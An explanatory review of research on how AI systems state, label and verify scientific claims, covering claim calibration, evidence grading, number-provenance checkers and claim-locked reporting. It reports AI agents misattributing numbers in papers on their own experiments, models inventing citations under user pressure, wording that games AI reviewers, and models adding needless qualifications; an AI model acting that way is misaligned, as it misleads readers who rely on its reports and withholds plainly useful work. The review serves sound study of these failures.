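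Like other generic statements, a claim about a whole class of models can be true, for example when every model shares a weakness. But the papers usually didn't test the best models available. On an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points between the models a paper tested and the best public model at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. The researchers had to estimate the testing date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any evaluation on a newer model, so their study doesn't show how many of the conclusions would change.

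AI-assisted writing may be making scientific prose less cautious. According to *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine learning papers from before and after the spread of language models, words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in abstracts. The drop coincides with the spread of language models, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it. Losing these words is also different from losing a limit on a study's scope, such as the age range of its participants. The appropriate level of caution also differs between fields. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences, where a proof may need no hedging, and weakest in the humanities and social sciences.

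### Comparing a paper's claims with its own results

An abstract that overstates its results is a poor standard for judging a summary. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with evidence in the rest of the paper. The team built it from 872 machine learning papers with public peer reviews, using a panel of eight language models.

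1. Software splits the abstract and introduction into sentences, and the panel picks out those that state the authors' own contributions or findings. This produced 10,641 claims.
2. For each claim, the panel selects supporting sentences, tables and figures from the body of the paper. A majority vote decides which to keep.
3. Each model gives the claim an overstatement score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It does this once from the paper alone, and again with each peer review as extra context.
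4. For the papers used in testing, the average of all these scores becomes the reference score.

The peer reviews raised scores by only 0.028 on average, and the scores with and without them were strongly correlated (r = 0.79).

To check the automated scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise each rated 30 claims with their evidence on a five-point scale. Agreement between the automated and human ratings was 0.62 (Krippendorff's alpha). This is moderately encouraging, but 30 claims is a small number for a system that scored more than 10,000 claims.

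The team then trained smaller models to predict the reference scores. The best, a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters, improved from 0.32 to 0.58 on a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.49 without this training. Because the reference scores come from the panel, these figures measure how closely a model matches the panel, which was itself checked against human judgement on only 30 claims.

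In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence from one paper fixed and changed only the wording of a claim. The trained model gave 0.85 to a version that began "We formally prove", since the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and described the effect as one of several scored 0.1. A third version scored 0.2, partly because it left out the conditions under which the effect occurred, so the model can detect a missing limit. However, a model that only responds to words such as "prove" and "suggest" could produce much the same scores. Keeping the wording fixed and weakening the evidence would test for this.

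### Adjusting the four parts of a claim

A score shows that a claim is too strong but not how to rewrite it. In *The Calibration Turn*, Li proposes adjusting all four parts of a claim to fit the evidence: its hypothesis, strength, boundary and modal status (such as "possible", "supported" or "discovered").

One of Li's examples is Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose and criticise hypotheses. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer, and researchers tested some of them on cells in the laboratory. To say that Co-Scientist discovered new AML treatments would overstate this result. Li gives a more careful version in one sentence, which divides roughly into the four parts below.

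| Part | Overstrong claim | Adjusted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | These drugs treat AML. | These drugs act against AML cells. |
| Strength | The drugs are new treatments. | Selected candidates showed anti-tumour activity. |
| Boundary | None stated, so readers will assume patients | Specific cell lines in the laboratory, with experts guiding the tests |
| Modal status | Discovered | Supported |

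Li describes the adjustment as a search among weaker claims. Let *C* be the original claim, *E* the evidence and *V* the test or reviewer that evaluated it. Write ↓*C* for all the claims no stronger than *C*, and *L*(*E*, *V*) for all the claims that the evidence licenses. The adjusted claims are then

Cal(*C*, *E*, *V*) = Max(↓*C* ∩ *L*(*E*, *V*)),

or the strongest claims that are in both sets. There can be more than one. Suppose someone writes "Ombradine lowers blood pressure in adults" on the basis of the trial in people aged 40 to 60. One repair is to narrow the boundary: "Ombradine lowered blood pressure in adults aged 40 to 60." Another is to change the modal status: "Ombradine may lower blood pressure in adults." Neither is stronger than the other, so the author has to choose. The first is usually more helpful, because it shows readers exactly where the evidence stops.

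Li offers a seven-level ladder for deciding what the evidence supports. The levels run from a proposed hypothesis (L0) through computational support (L1), support in one experimental system (L2), independent replication (L3), a causal mechanism (L4) and a general regularity (L5) to a practical application (L6). The laboratory tests in the AML example fit L2, while "new treatments" is an L6 claim. Some evidence is harder to place. A single randomised trial can provide good evidence of cause and effect before anyone has replicated it, so it can meet part of L4 without meeting L3. Li calls the ladder a template that each field must adapt.

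The framework also covers what a text implies. Every sentence in an article may be supported by the evidence while the title or main figure suggests something stronger. An editor who checks only sentences would miss this, and a claim record that stores only sentences would not include it.

All of this remains a proposal. Li includes a simulation only as an illustration, and it uses artificial data. Nobody has shown that different people would assign the same claim to the same level. Other work offers partial support. RIGOURATE's score resembles the gap that Li defines between what a claim requires and what the evidence provides, and it agreed reasonably well with people's judgements on 30 claims. The experiment with Luna and Sonnet 5 suggests that models can match their wording to evidence when they have the documents and clear instructions. Other systems use rules to limit the wording before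 they write any text.

### Whether AI reviewers reward broader wording

Authors have less reason to state limits if reviewers mark them down for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, using 120 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in opposite directions along six dimensions of style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Five AI models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites under standard and strict instructions.

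One dimension was scope. Broader versions generalised the findings as far as the evidence allowed, and narrower versions tied them to the settings the authors had tested. Broader wording raised the overall score by 0.136 points on average, and narrower wording lowered it by 0.289. Both effects are small compared with that of strict instructions, which lowered scores by 1.36 points. Emphasis on favourable results and on novelty also had larger effects than scope.

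The penalty for narrow wording is the more worrying result because it falls on authors who state limits carefully. Rewriting alone is unlikely to explain it, since changes to vocabulary and sentence structure moved the average score by less than 0.02 in either direction. But the reviewers differed greatly. Narrower wording changed GPT-5.5's scores by less than 0.1 in every combination of rewriter and instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to give lower scores after any rewriting, and in one combination it lowered scores even for the broader versions.

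The broader versions were supposed to stay within the evidence, so the result doesn't show that AI reviewers reward false claims. Some versions may still have gone beyond it. The rewriting models were told to preserve the findings and the boundaries of the evidence, but they did not have to preserve the exact meaning of each sentence, and the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and code.

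The experiment had no human reviewers, and evidence on what people prefer is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training favour confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to overgeneralise. Yet in the survey by Peters and colleagues, readers rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generic ones. They rated hedged conclusions as less credible, and several complained that a sentence with "might" has almost no content. A stated limit such as "in adults aged 40 to 60" avoids that complaint because it narrows the claim without making it vague.

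## Labelling the kind of evidence behind each statement

A statement in a research report may come from an analysis of data, a published paper or the writer's own reasoning about the two. An AI system can be much less reliable at one of these than another, so knowing which kind each statement is helps readers decide what to check first. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists grade 102 statements from reports by Edison Scientific's AI research system of the same name. The scientists judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted results.

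### Code, papers and interpretation in Kosmos

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature, then adds summaries of the results to a shared store, which it uses to plan the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves an average of 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code together with its output.

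For the test, Mitchener and colleagues took statements from three reports and sorted them into types themselves. The graders did not see the cited code or papers, and their instructions depended on the type:

- For data analysis, they ran their own analysis of the same dataset and judged whether it supported the central idea of the statement.
- For literature, they searched for papers that confirmed or contradicted the statement.
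- For interpretation, they assumed that the reported results were correct and judged whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference.

The paper gives only percentages, but a single set of whole numbers fits them.

| Type of statement | Graded | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 8 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 5 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 8 | 57.9% |
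| All | 102 | 81 | 21 | 79.4% |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but 19 interpretations are too few to measure it well. Their true accuracy could be between about 36% and 77%. A reader with time to check 19 of these statements would find about four errors by choosing at random and eight by choosing the interpretations. Checking the interpretations would still leave 13 errors in the other statements, so the label can help a reader decide what to check first, but it does not justify skipping the rest.

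The type of evidence also affects how to check a statement. A grader redid the calculation in one of Kosmos's data analyses and found that it had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Redoing the calculation wouldn't help with one of the faulty interpretations. Kosmos reported that 31.0% of a certain membrane fat was polyunsaturated in mice that had cooled down and 30.0% in mice kept warm, and concluded that the shift could help protect cell membranes in the cold. The grader doubted that such a small change mattered, especially as the percentage for untreated mice fell in between.

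The literature figure doesn't show how often the cited papers supported the statements, because the graders looked for their own sources. The interpretation figure may be too high, since a sensible conclusion from a faulty analysis could still pass. Kosmos's links distinguish code from papers but don't mark interpretation, so readers can't use them to find the weakest statements.

A link to a source can hide what kind of evidence supports a claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an AI system that attributed two findings to earlier work called MACLA. Auditors traced the wording to a summary inside the system, but the record contained no abstract or text from MACLA, so they marked the claim as unverifiable. Labelling the claim "literature" would have made it look better supported than it was.

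In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) later tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation. They checked whether the genes Kosmos had picked were better predictors than randomly chosen genes from the same dataset.

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-damage genes before radiation predicts how strongly a cell responds. About 76% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong.
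- It proposed that the gene CDO1 predicts part of the response in breast cancer cells. Only 0.4% of random genes did as well.
- It proposed a set of 12 genes to predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. The set ranked patients better than 98% of random sets, but the size of its effect was not unusual.

Nusrat and Nusrat count one result as false, one as well supported and one as uncertain. They leave out a second gene, OGT, which Kosmos had proposed alongside CDO1 and which did no better than chance. "False" is also too strong for the first hypothesis, because the test used only four cell lines. With four, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the data could not have confirmed the hypothesis either. Labelling the evidence "correlation across four cell lines" would warn readers better than "data analysis".

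### How medicine grades certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system in medicine for going from the type of study to a level of certainty. It rates all the evidence about one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that high certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.

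Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from other studies usually starts with a low one. The dental review *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity* describes an exception. When reviewers use ROBINS-I, a tool that assesses non-randomised studies for bias on the same scale as trials, evidence from those studies also starts with a high rating, and reviewers lower it for any bias they find.

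*Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* lists five reasons to lower the level:

- risk of bias, or weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, when the studies' participants, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question
- imprecision, often because there were too few participants
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished

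Reviewers can raise the level if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if remaining differences between groups would have made it look smaller than it is. A serious concern lowers the level by one step and a very serious concern by two, according to *Potential benefits of music-based therapies on rehabilitation outcomes*, a 2026 review that follows the current guidance.

Suppose the only evidence on ombradine, an imaginary blood pressure drug, is a trial in 200 adults aged 40 to 60 that found a difference of 6 mmHg (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). One group of reviewers asks whether the drug works in people of that age, and another asks about people over 75.

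| Step | Ages 40 to 60 | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Start: randomised trial | High | High |
| Risk of bias: no serious concern | High | High |
| Indirectness: participants too young for the second question | High | Moderate |
| Imprecision: wide confidence interval | Moderate | Low |

The label "randomised trial" describes the source, so it stays the same whatever the claim. The GRADE level also depends on the claim, so software can't store it once with the source and reuse it. If a summary drops the age range from the claim, as many AI summaries do, the old level no longer applies.

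### Labels to look up and labels to judge

A paper usually states whether a study was randomised and how many people took part, but rating the certainty of the evidence as moderate or low takes judgement. AI systems agree with people much more often on study design and sample size than on certainty.

Some reviewers already use AI to identify study designs. In *Precision Medicine in Plant Food Allergy*, published in 2026, GPT-4 classified each article by design and then applied the risk-of-bias tool for that design, alongside human reviewers. Misclassifying an article would lead the model to use the wrong tool. The figures below come from related tasks, so they give only indirect evidence about how well models classify designs.

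*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a tool called URSE on 115 Cochrane reviews and found it 97% accurate on the number of participants. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items in STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies. They agreed less with people on complex questions about methods. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a model rating systematic reviews was more than 80% accurate on every yes-or-no item. When it repeated the task 60 times, it gave the same answer every time on 18 of 27 items.

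A yes-or-no scale can also conceal disagreement. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* compared AI and human ratings of 110 papers on a four-point scale. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across the 26 items. When the researchers reduced the same ratings to two categories, the best item reached 0.76 because smaller differences no longer counted as disagreement.

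Risk of bias is harder to assess. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, from March 2026, compared four models' ratings with human ratings. On Cochrane's original tool, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. Kappa can be low when most trials get the same rating, and another measure of agreement, AC2, ranged from 0.51 to 0.55. On the revised tool, RoB 2, kappa was only 0.06 to 0.13, and none of the four models was reliably better than chance.

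*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2025 study, gives separate results for each part of RoB 2. It compared the AI judgements with those in published Cochrane reviews and those of another group of reviewers. The table shows how often they matched.

| Part of RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| How the trial randomised people | 75% | 85% |
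| Departures from the planned treatment | 50–57.5% | 55–65% |
| Selective reporting of results | 73.8% | 93.8% |

The AI did fairly well on randomisation, which papers often describe directly. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* also found that agreement between the AI and human reviewers on randomisation was about as high as agreement between two people, but agreement on the overall rating fell short of the best human figures. In the last row of the table, the same AI judgements scored 20 points higher against one set of reviewers than the other, so the two sets must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the trials. A low score against one set of reviewers therefore doesn't always mean the AI is wrong.

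Small errors in separate judgements can also add up to a wrong GRADE level. URSE's accuracy was 97% for participant numbers, 73% for risk of bias, 90% for differences between studies and 98% for the quality of the review. If these errors were independent and each changed the final level, URSE would get the level right 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.98). It agreed with people 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

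URSE does well on differences between studies because it relies on I², a statistic that measures them. EvidenceGRADEr, a language-model classifier, scored only 0.31 out of 1 on GRADE's inconsistency domain, according to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but a judgement is easier to automate when a number represents it, although the number may not capture everything a reviewer would consider.

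GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's own tool, uses fixed rules with human oversight. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes its first version and a plan to add generative AI later. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices that a person must still make or check, including the exact question and the smallest effect that matters to patients. In the ombradine example, someone has to decide whether a fall of 1 mmHg would be worthwhile before judging whether an interval from 1 to 11 is too wide.

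The evidence supports using AI to fill in facts such as the number of participants, with spot checks against the paper. It probably supports using AI to fill in study design too, though that needs direct testing. It doesn't support accepting an AI system's certainty grade without review. Many of these studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may do better, but the STROBE study found a similar divide with newer models.

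### Claim labels in Paper Pilot

The Kosmos team sorted statements after the reports were complete. In *Paper Pilot*, the writing system for the applied sciences, a language model labels each claim as part of the drafting process. One label gives its subject: literature, method, result, interpretation, contribution or limitation. The other gives its standing:

- A grounded fact has direct support from a source, a computation or information the author supplied.
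- An inference is an interpretation of the available evidence.
- An assumption is an unverified condition that the draft depends on.
- A placeholder marks missing information.

The human author reviews the labels and can change them. A section can't enter the manuscript while important claims are still assumptions or placeholders, unless the author accepts them.

The Kosmos results suggest that the boundary between fact and inference matters most, but Paper Pilot's developers say they have not measured how accurately the system labels claims. They also haven't checked whether different models assign the same labels. "Grounded fact" is a broad category. When the developers used the system to write their own paper, the category included anything the author had told the model. Readers therefore need the separate evidence field to tell a published source from the author's word.

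The developers tested placeholders by asking GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to write about six topics using four papers that covered only four of the topics. When told to mark gaps, the models marked 88 of 90. Without those instructions they marked none, and GPT-5.2 invented a quarter of its citations. When the developers then posed as a user who insisted that an editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o mini supplied invented or unapproved citations for 72% of the missing topics and GPT-5.2 for 8%. A topic with no source is also easier to mark than a claim that goes slightly beyond its source.

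### Recording who made each judgement

The label "randomised trial" is of little use if the trial didn't happen as described. Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments*, present INSPECT-AI, a tool that helps reviewers decide whether to trust published trials. It automates part of INSPECT-SR, a list of 21 checks that Cochrane endorses. One check is whether researchers registered the trial before recruiting participants, since late registration makes it easier to change the plan unnoticed. It works as follows:

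1. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracts the registration number and the date recruitment began from the paper, with a short explanation.
2. Software looks up the registration date in a public registry.
3. A fixed rule compares the dates and suggests a concern if registration came second.
4. A human reviewer accepts, changes or overrides the suggestion and explains the decision.

In INSPECT-AI, the language model only finds information that a reviewer can verify in the paper, and a person makes the final judgement. INSPECT-AI records the evidence, each step, and whether a human reviewer or an automated agent carried out that step. Reviewers appear under pseudonyms. The public collection holds 140 assessments of 95 papers, so readers can compare how different people judged some of the same trials.

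In a pilot with 13 volunteers, nine found the tool fairly or very user-friendly. The pilot didn't test whether the tool's suggestions were correct or whether reviewers caught more problems with it. Researchers could use records of this kind to help assess correctness by comparing the automated suggestions with the reviewers' final decisions. Some reviewers would also need to work without seeing the suggestions, because people may accept a suggestion they would not have reached themselves.

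## Fixing numbers and conclusions before the text is written

A label such as "data analysis" is misleading if the number beside it came from a different analysis. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in those papers were in the agents' files, but only as the value of some other quantity, experiment or run. One way to prevent such errors is to have software determine a report's numbers and conclusions before a language model writes any text.

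### Real numbers with the wrong meaning

The papers came from the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own computational studies, and nine AI agents attempted each one. The agents had instructions that every number must trace to an entry in the experiment logs, but 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check by an AI judge.

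Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 52% of the checks comparing a paper's description of the work with its code failed, as did 38% of the checks on numbers. One agent, for example, reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320. Checks for overt cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, failed only about 1% of the time. The pass rate depends on the judge, however. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 6 of 30 papers that the team regraded, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12.

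Members of the team then labelled 256 numbers by hand. After they set aside 45 settings and extraction errors, 211 results remained.

| Label | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | The value appears nowhere in the files | 6 |

The sample contained extra numbers that software had already confirmed. After a correction for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers had the wrong source. Other figures in the study imply that between a quarter and a third of all reported results lacked support. One paper reported an error of 0.045 for a new method, but that number was a standard deviation from a different test. In another, the agent gave its new method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was trying to beat.

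### Matching a number to a log entry

An agent's files can contain thousands of results, and the same value may appear many times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses the surrounding words to decide which entry a number refers to:

1. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. A percentage such as 8.04% can also match 0.0804.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (*C*) with the words that identify each entry (*E*), such as a file name or column heading. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|), where |*C* ∪ *E*| counts all the different words in either set.
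3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values that differ from the reported number by 2 to 10 units in the last decimal place.
4. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

If the paper's sentence has nine informative words, the entry has four, and they share three, the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. In a real case, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched this value. One, named "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified the number. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker correctly left the number uncertified.

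A simple search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers and 88% of decoys, which are wrong by construction. This weakens the study's main finding, because if almost any plausible number appears somewhere in the files, an invented number would usually be labeled "wrong source" too. For instance, one agent reported an overhead factor of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Other cases, such as a score credited to the wrong method, look like real mix-ups. The 81% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of unsupported numbers that the agents misattributed.

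Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, but in the final test it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. In that test, 57% of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two work well together. Among numbers the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

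The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, though it could process only four of those papers. The average was 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5, one of those seven, averaged 14%, although the AI judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper.

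### Why correct numbers are not enough

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. The idea is a few years old. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a language model places references to the fields of a data table in its text, so that readers can see where each value came from. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) presents data-to-paper, a system that can link every number in a paper to a table, then to an output file, and then to the lines of code that produced it.

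A paper can report correct numbers and still draw a wrong conclusion. When data-to-paper repeated a published study of newborn intensive care ten times, all ten analyses were correct, but two of the papers misinterpreted the results. Overclaiming was the most common fault in *K-Bench* (2026), which tested newer AI agents on real scientific requests. At least one of three judges found it in 54.4% of runs, but all three agreed on it in only 12.9%, so the true rate is uncertain.

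ScientistOne, a research system from Google Cloud, checks numbers and conclusions before it drafts a paper. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScientistOne* that the system first writes notes in which each factual claim is tagged with its evidence, such as a line in a log. It uses fixed rules to check that the evidence exists and that the scores match, and a language model to look for overclaims. After turning the notes into a paper, it checks the sentences again, because rewording can introduce new errors.

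The team also reran the code behind papers from ScientistOne and four other systems. The reruns confirmed the reported score in 42% of the worst system's papers and in all 12 ScientistOne papers checked. The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, so a test by another group would be more convincing. ScientistOne also leaves the wording of its conclusions to a language model.

### Claim-locked reporting

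Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, take most of that choice away from the model. Their method, claim-locked reporting, has six parts:

1. The evidence record holds results that a statistical analysis has already produced.
2. The claim builder turns the record into a claim ledger, a list of everything the report may claim. Each entry stores a claim's source, numbers, direction of effect and permitted strength of wording. If the software can't find a source, it doesn't create the claim.
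3. The risk auditor compares each claim with a list of known problems, such as false patterns that arise when people move in a brain scanner. It can attach a warning but can't change the claim.
4. The policy controller applies a rule for each warning. It can weaken the permitted wording or remove the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording.
5. The renderer, a fixed program, prints the numbers, tables and directions from the ledger.
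6. A language model writes short passages to connect them.

A ledger entry is a claim record with two useful additions, the permitted strength of the claim and a list of forbidden phrases. These restrict what the model may write, whereas a list of scope limits only helps a later reader check the text.

The main example uses brain scans from 248 people with obesity and 180 people of normal weight. Researchers measured how closely activity rises and falls together in each pair of 246 brain regions, which gives 30,135 possible connections. A third of them, 10,041, differed between the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index (BMI), only 8 did. Without the ledger entry, a system could copy the numbers correctly and still report that obesity alters 10,041 brain connections.

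| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The statistical models before and after adjustment for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041 connections before, 8 after, a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | Absorbed after adjustment for BMI |
| Risk | BMI defines the groups and is also the variable in the adjustment |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden phrases | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

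The renderer prints both counts, so the report can't give the larger one alone. The language model cautiously adds that the group difference largely reflects BMI.

The scans can't separate the effect of belonging to the obese group from the effect of BMI, because BMI fully determines who is in which group. People in one group have a BMI below 25, and people in the other have a BMI of 30 or more. Once the analysis accounts for BMI, it has little power left to detect a separate difference between the groups, so the count would probably fall sharply whether or not obesity is related to brain activity. The scans therefore don't show that the two are unrelated. Fan and colleagues present the example as a test of reporting, not as a biological finding.

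### Tests on brain scans and clinical trials

Fan and colleagues compared their method with six others, all of which received the same evidence record. In the first, free-form writing, the language model had only a general instruction to stay with the evidence. The next three added, respectively, a stricter instruction to be faithful, a fixed output structure, and a requirement to cite blocks of evidence. In the fifth, a second step checked and revised a finished draft. In the sixth, a hybrid template, the model chose which values to report and a fixed program printed them.

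The imaging test used the scans above and a public collection of scans from 712 adults. Two language models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each wrote five reports per collection, making 20 reports per method. The other test used 200 records from Evidence Inference 2.0, a public set of questions about clinical trials. Two models each processed every record twice, making 800 reports per method.

Reproducibility is the share of numbers that repeated reports on the same evidence have in common. If one report gives 10,041, 8 and 428, and another gives 10,041, 428 and 550, they share two of four different numbers, or 50%. The measure is lenient because numbers within 5% of each other count as the same. The table also shows how many sentences per imaging report used strong words such as "conclusive" without a hedge, and how many of 120 trial reports reversed the direction of the result.

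| Method | Reproducibility, imaging | Reproducibility, trials | Strong sentences | Reversed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 32.3% | 74.7% | 2.95 | 14 |
| Faithfulness instruction | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.95 | 10 |
| Fixed structure | 22.0% | 90.0% | 1.85 | 13 |
| Cited evidence blocks | 24.1% | 73.2% | 1.50 | 6 |
| Check and revise | 15.2% | 74.8% | 2.75 | 11 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 2.25 | 17 |
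| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.75 | 0 |

Claim-locked reporting beat the hybrid template by 37.4 percentage points on imaging (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 59.7) and 20.5 points on trials (17.8 to 23.1). Fan and colleagues emphasise this comparison because both methods print numbers with a fixed program, so the gap should come mainly from who selects the claims. On trials, however, the strongest competitor was a fixed structure, which reached 90.0%, so the lead over the best alternative was 10 points.

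In tests with parts of the system switched off, imaging reproducibility was 85.0% when the language model wrote from the builder's claims and typed the numbers itself. Adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%. Adding the risk auditor and policy controller as well barely changed reproducibility, but it cut strong sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

### Stable reports can still be wrong

High reproducibility follows almost directly from the design, because the same ledger always gives the same numbers. If the ledger contains a wrong number, every report repeats it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a report can be "reproducibly incorrect", and they checked correctness separately.

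A reviewer who didn't know which method had produced each report judged the direction of the result in 840 reports on 30 trials. The claim-locked reports kept the right direction in 116 cases, left it unclear in four and never reversed it. The other methods reversed 5.6% to 14.3% of the results whose direction was clear. A second reviewer agreed on 49 of 50 reports, so the labels seem reliable. However, the evidence record already contained the correct direction, and the software carried it through the ledger. The audit therefore shows that the system preserves the direction during writing, but doesn't test whether it can work out the direction from a trial report.

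The trial test also left out findings of no significant difference. All 200 records reported an increase (112) or a decrease (88). This is a serious gap, because a writer can easily make an inconclusive result sound like a benefit. Suppose the trial of ombradine, the imaginary blood pressure drug, found no clear difference in sleep. The ledger would need an entry for "no clear difference" and a rule against phrases such as "improved sleep". Fan and colleagues accept that such results need their own neutral category, but they haven't tested one.

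An automatic check found an average of 0.23 unexplained numbers per claim-locked trial report, compared with 0.11 per template report. When the researchers read the flagged reports, they found no invented statistical results in the claim-locked ones, but they found them in 2.5% of the template reports and 5.9% of the free-form reports.

Four reviewers counted wording faults in imaging reports without being told which method had produced them. Strong, unhedged statements averaged 2.55 in free-form reports, 1.85 in template reports and 0.60 in claim-locked reports. The corresponding counts of unsupported content were 1.65, 2.33 and 0.53. All the auditors were authors or members of the research team. They may also have recognised the claim-locked reports by their fixed layout, which matters more when judging tone than when judging whether a value rose or fell.

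Claim-locked reports scored lowest on FActScore, an automatic measure of how many facts in a text have support in its source. They scored 0.55 out of 1, while the other six scored between 0.77 and 0.86. Fan and colleagues blame the measure. It gave a perfect score to a free-form report that reversed a result but reused the right numbers, and zero to a claim-locked report that correctly showed a rise from 2.77 to 5.76. Two examples can't account for the whole gap, though. The second report also expressed the increase only through the two numbers, which a hurried reader might miss too. The study didn't measure how well people understood the reports.

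Claim-locked reporting also needs results that are already computed and stored in a structured form. Each field needs its own types of claim, list of names and list of risks, and the auditor can only catch problems that its designers anticipated. A literature review starts from prose, so a person or a model would first have to extract the findings, and any mistake in extraction would carry through to every report. Errors would be most likely at this step, because language models often overgeneralise when they summarise studies.

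### The cost of rules that only weaken claims

Because the policy controller can't strengthen wording, it can't repair a claim that is already too cautious. Some recent models add too much caution even without such a rule. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, qualifications with no basis in the material provided appeared 1.30 times per 100 words in GPT-6 Astra's revisions, compared with 0.04 in the originals. The model also retracted 7.9% of the original claims.

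Two doctoral students compared a sample of these changes with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. In a small study, people found such rewrites harder to read, while AI reviewers gave them higher scores. The models added almost no qualifications when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, but a request for scientific accuracy was enough to make them add some.

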